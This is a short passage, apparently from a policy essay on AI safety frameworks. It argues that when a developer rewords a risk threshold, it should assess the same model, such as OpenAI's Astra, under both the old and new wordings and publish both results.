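The wording of a threshold can also change, as Anthropic's did twice in 2026. Developers have good reasons to correct a poor definition, but a change can make earlier and later decisions impossible to compare. The developer should therefore assess the same model under both wordings and publish both results, much as in a bridge run. If OpenAI replaces the framework under which it judged Astra, it could begin by reassessing Astra under the new one.
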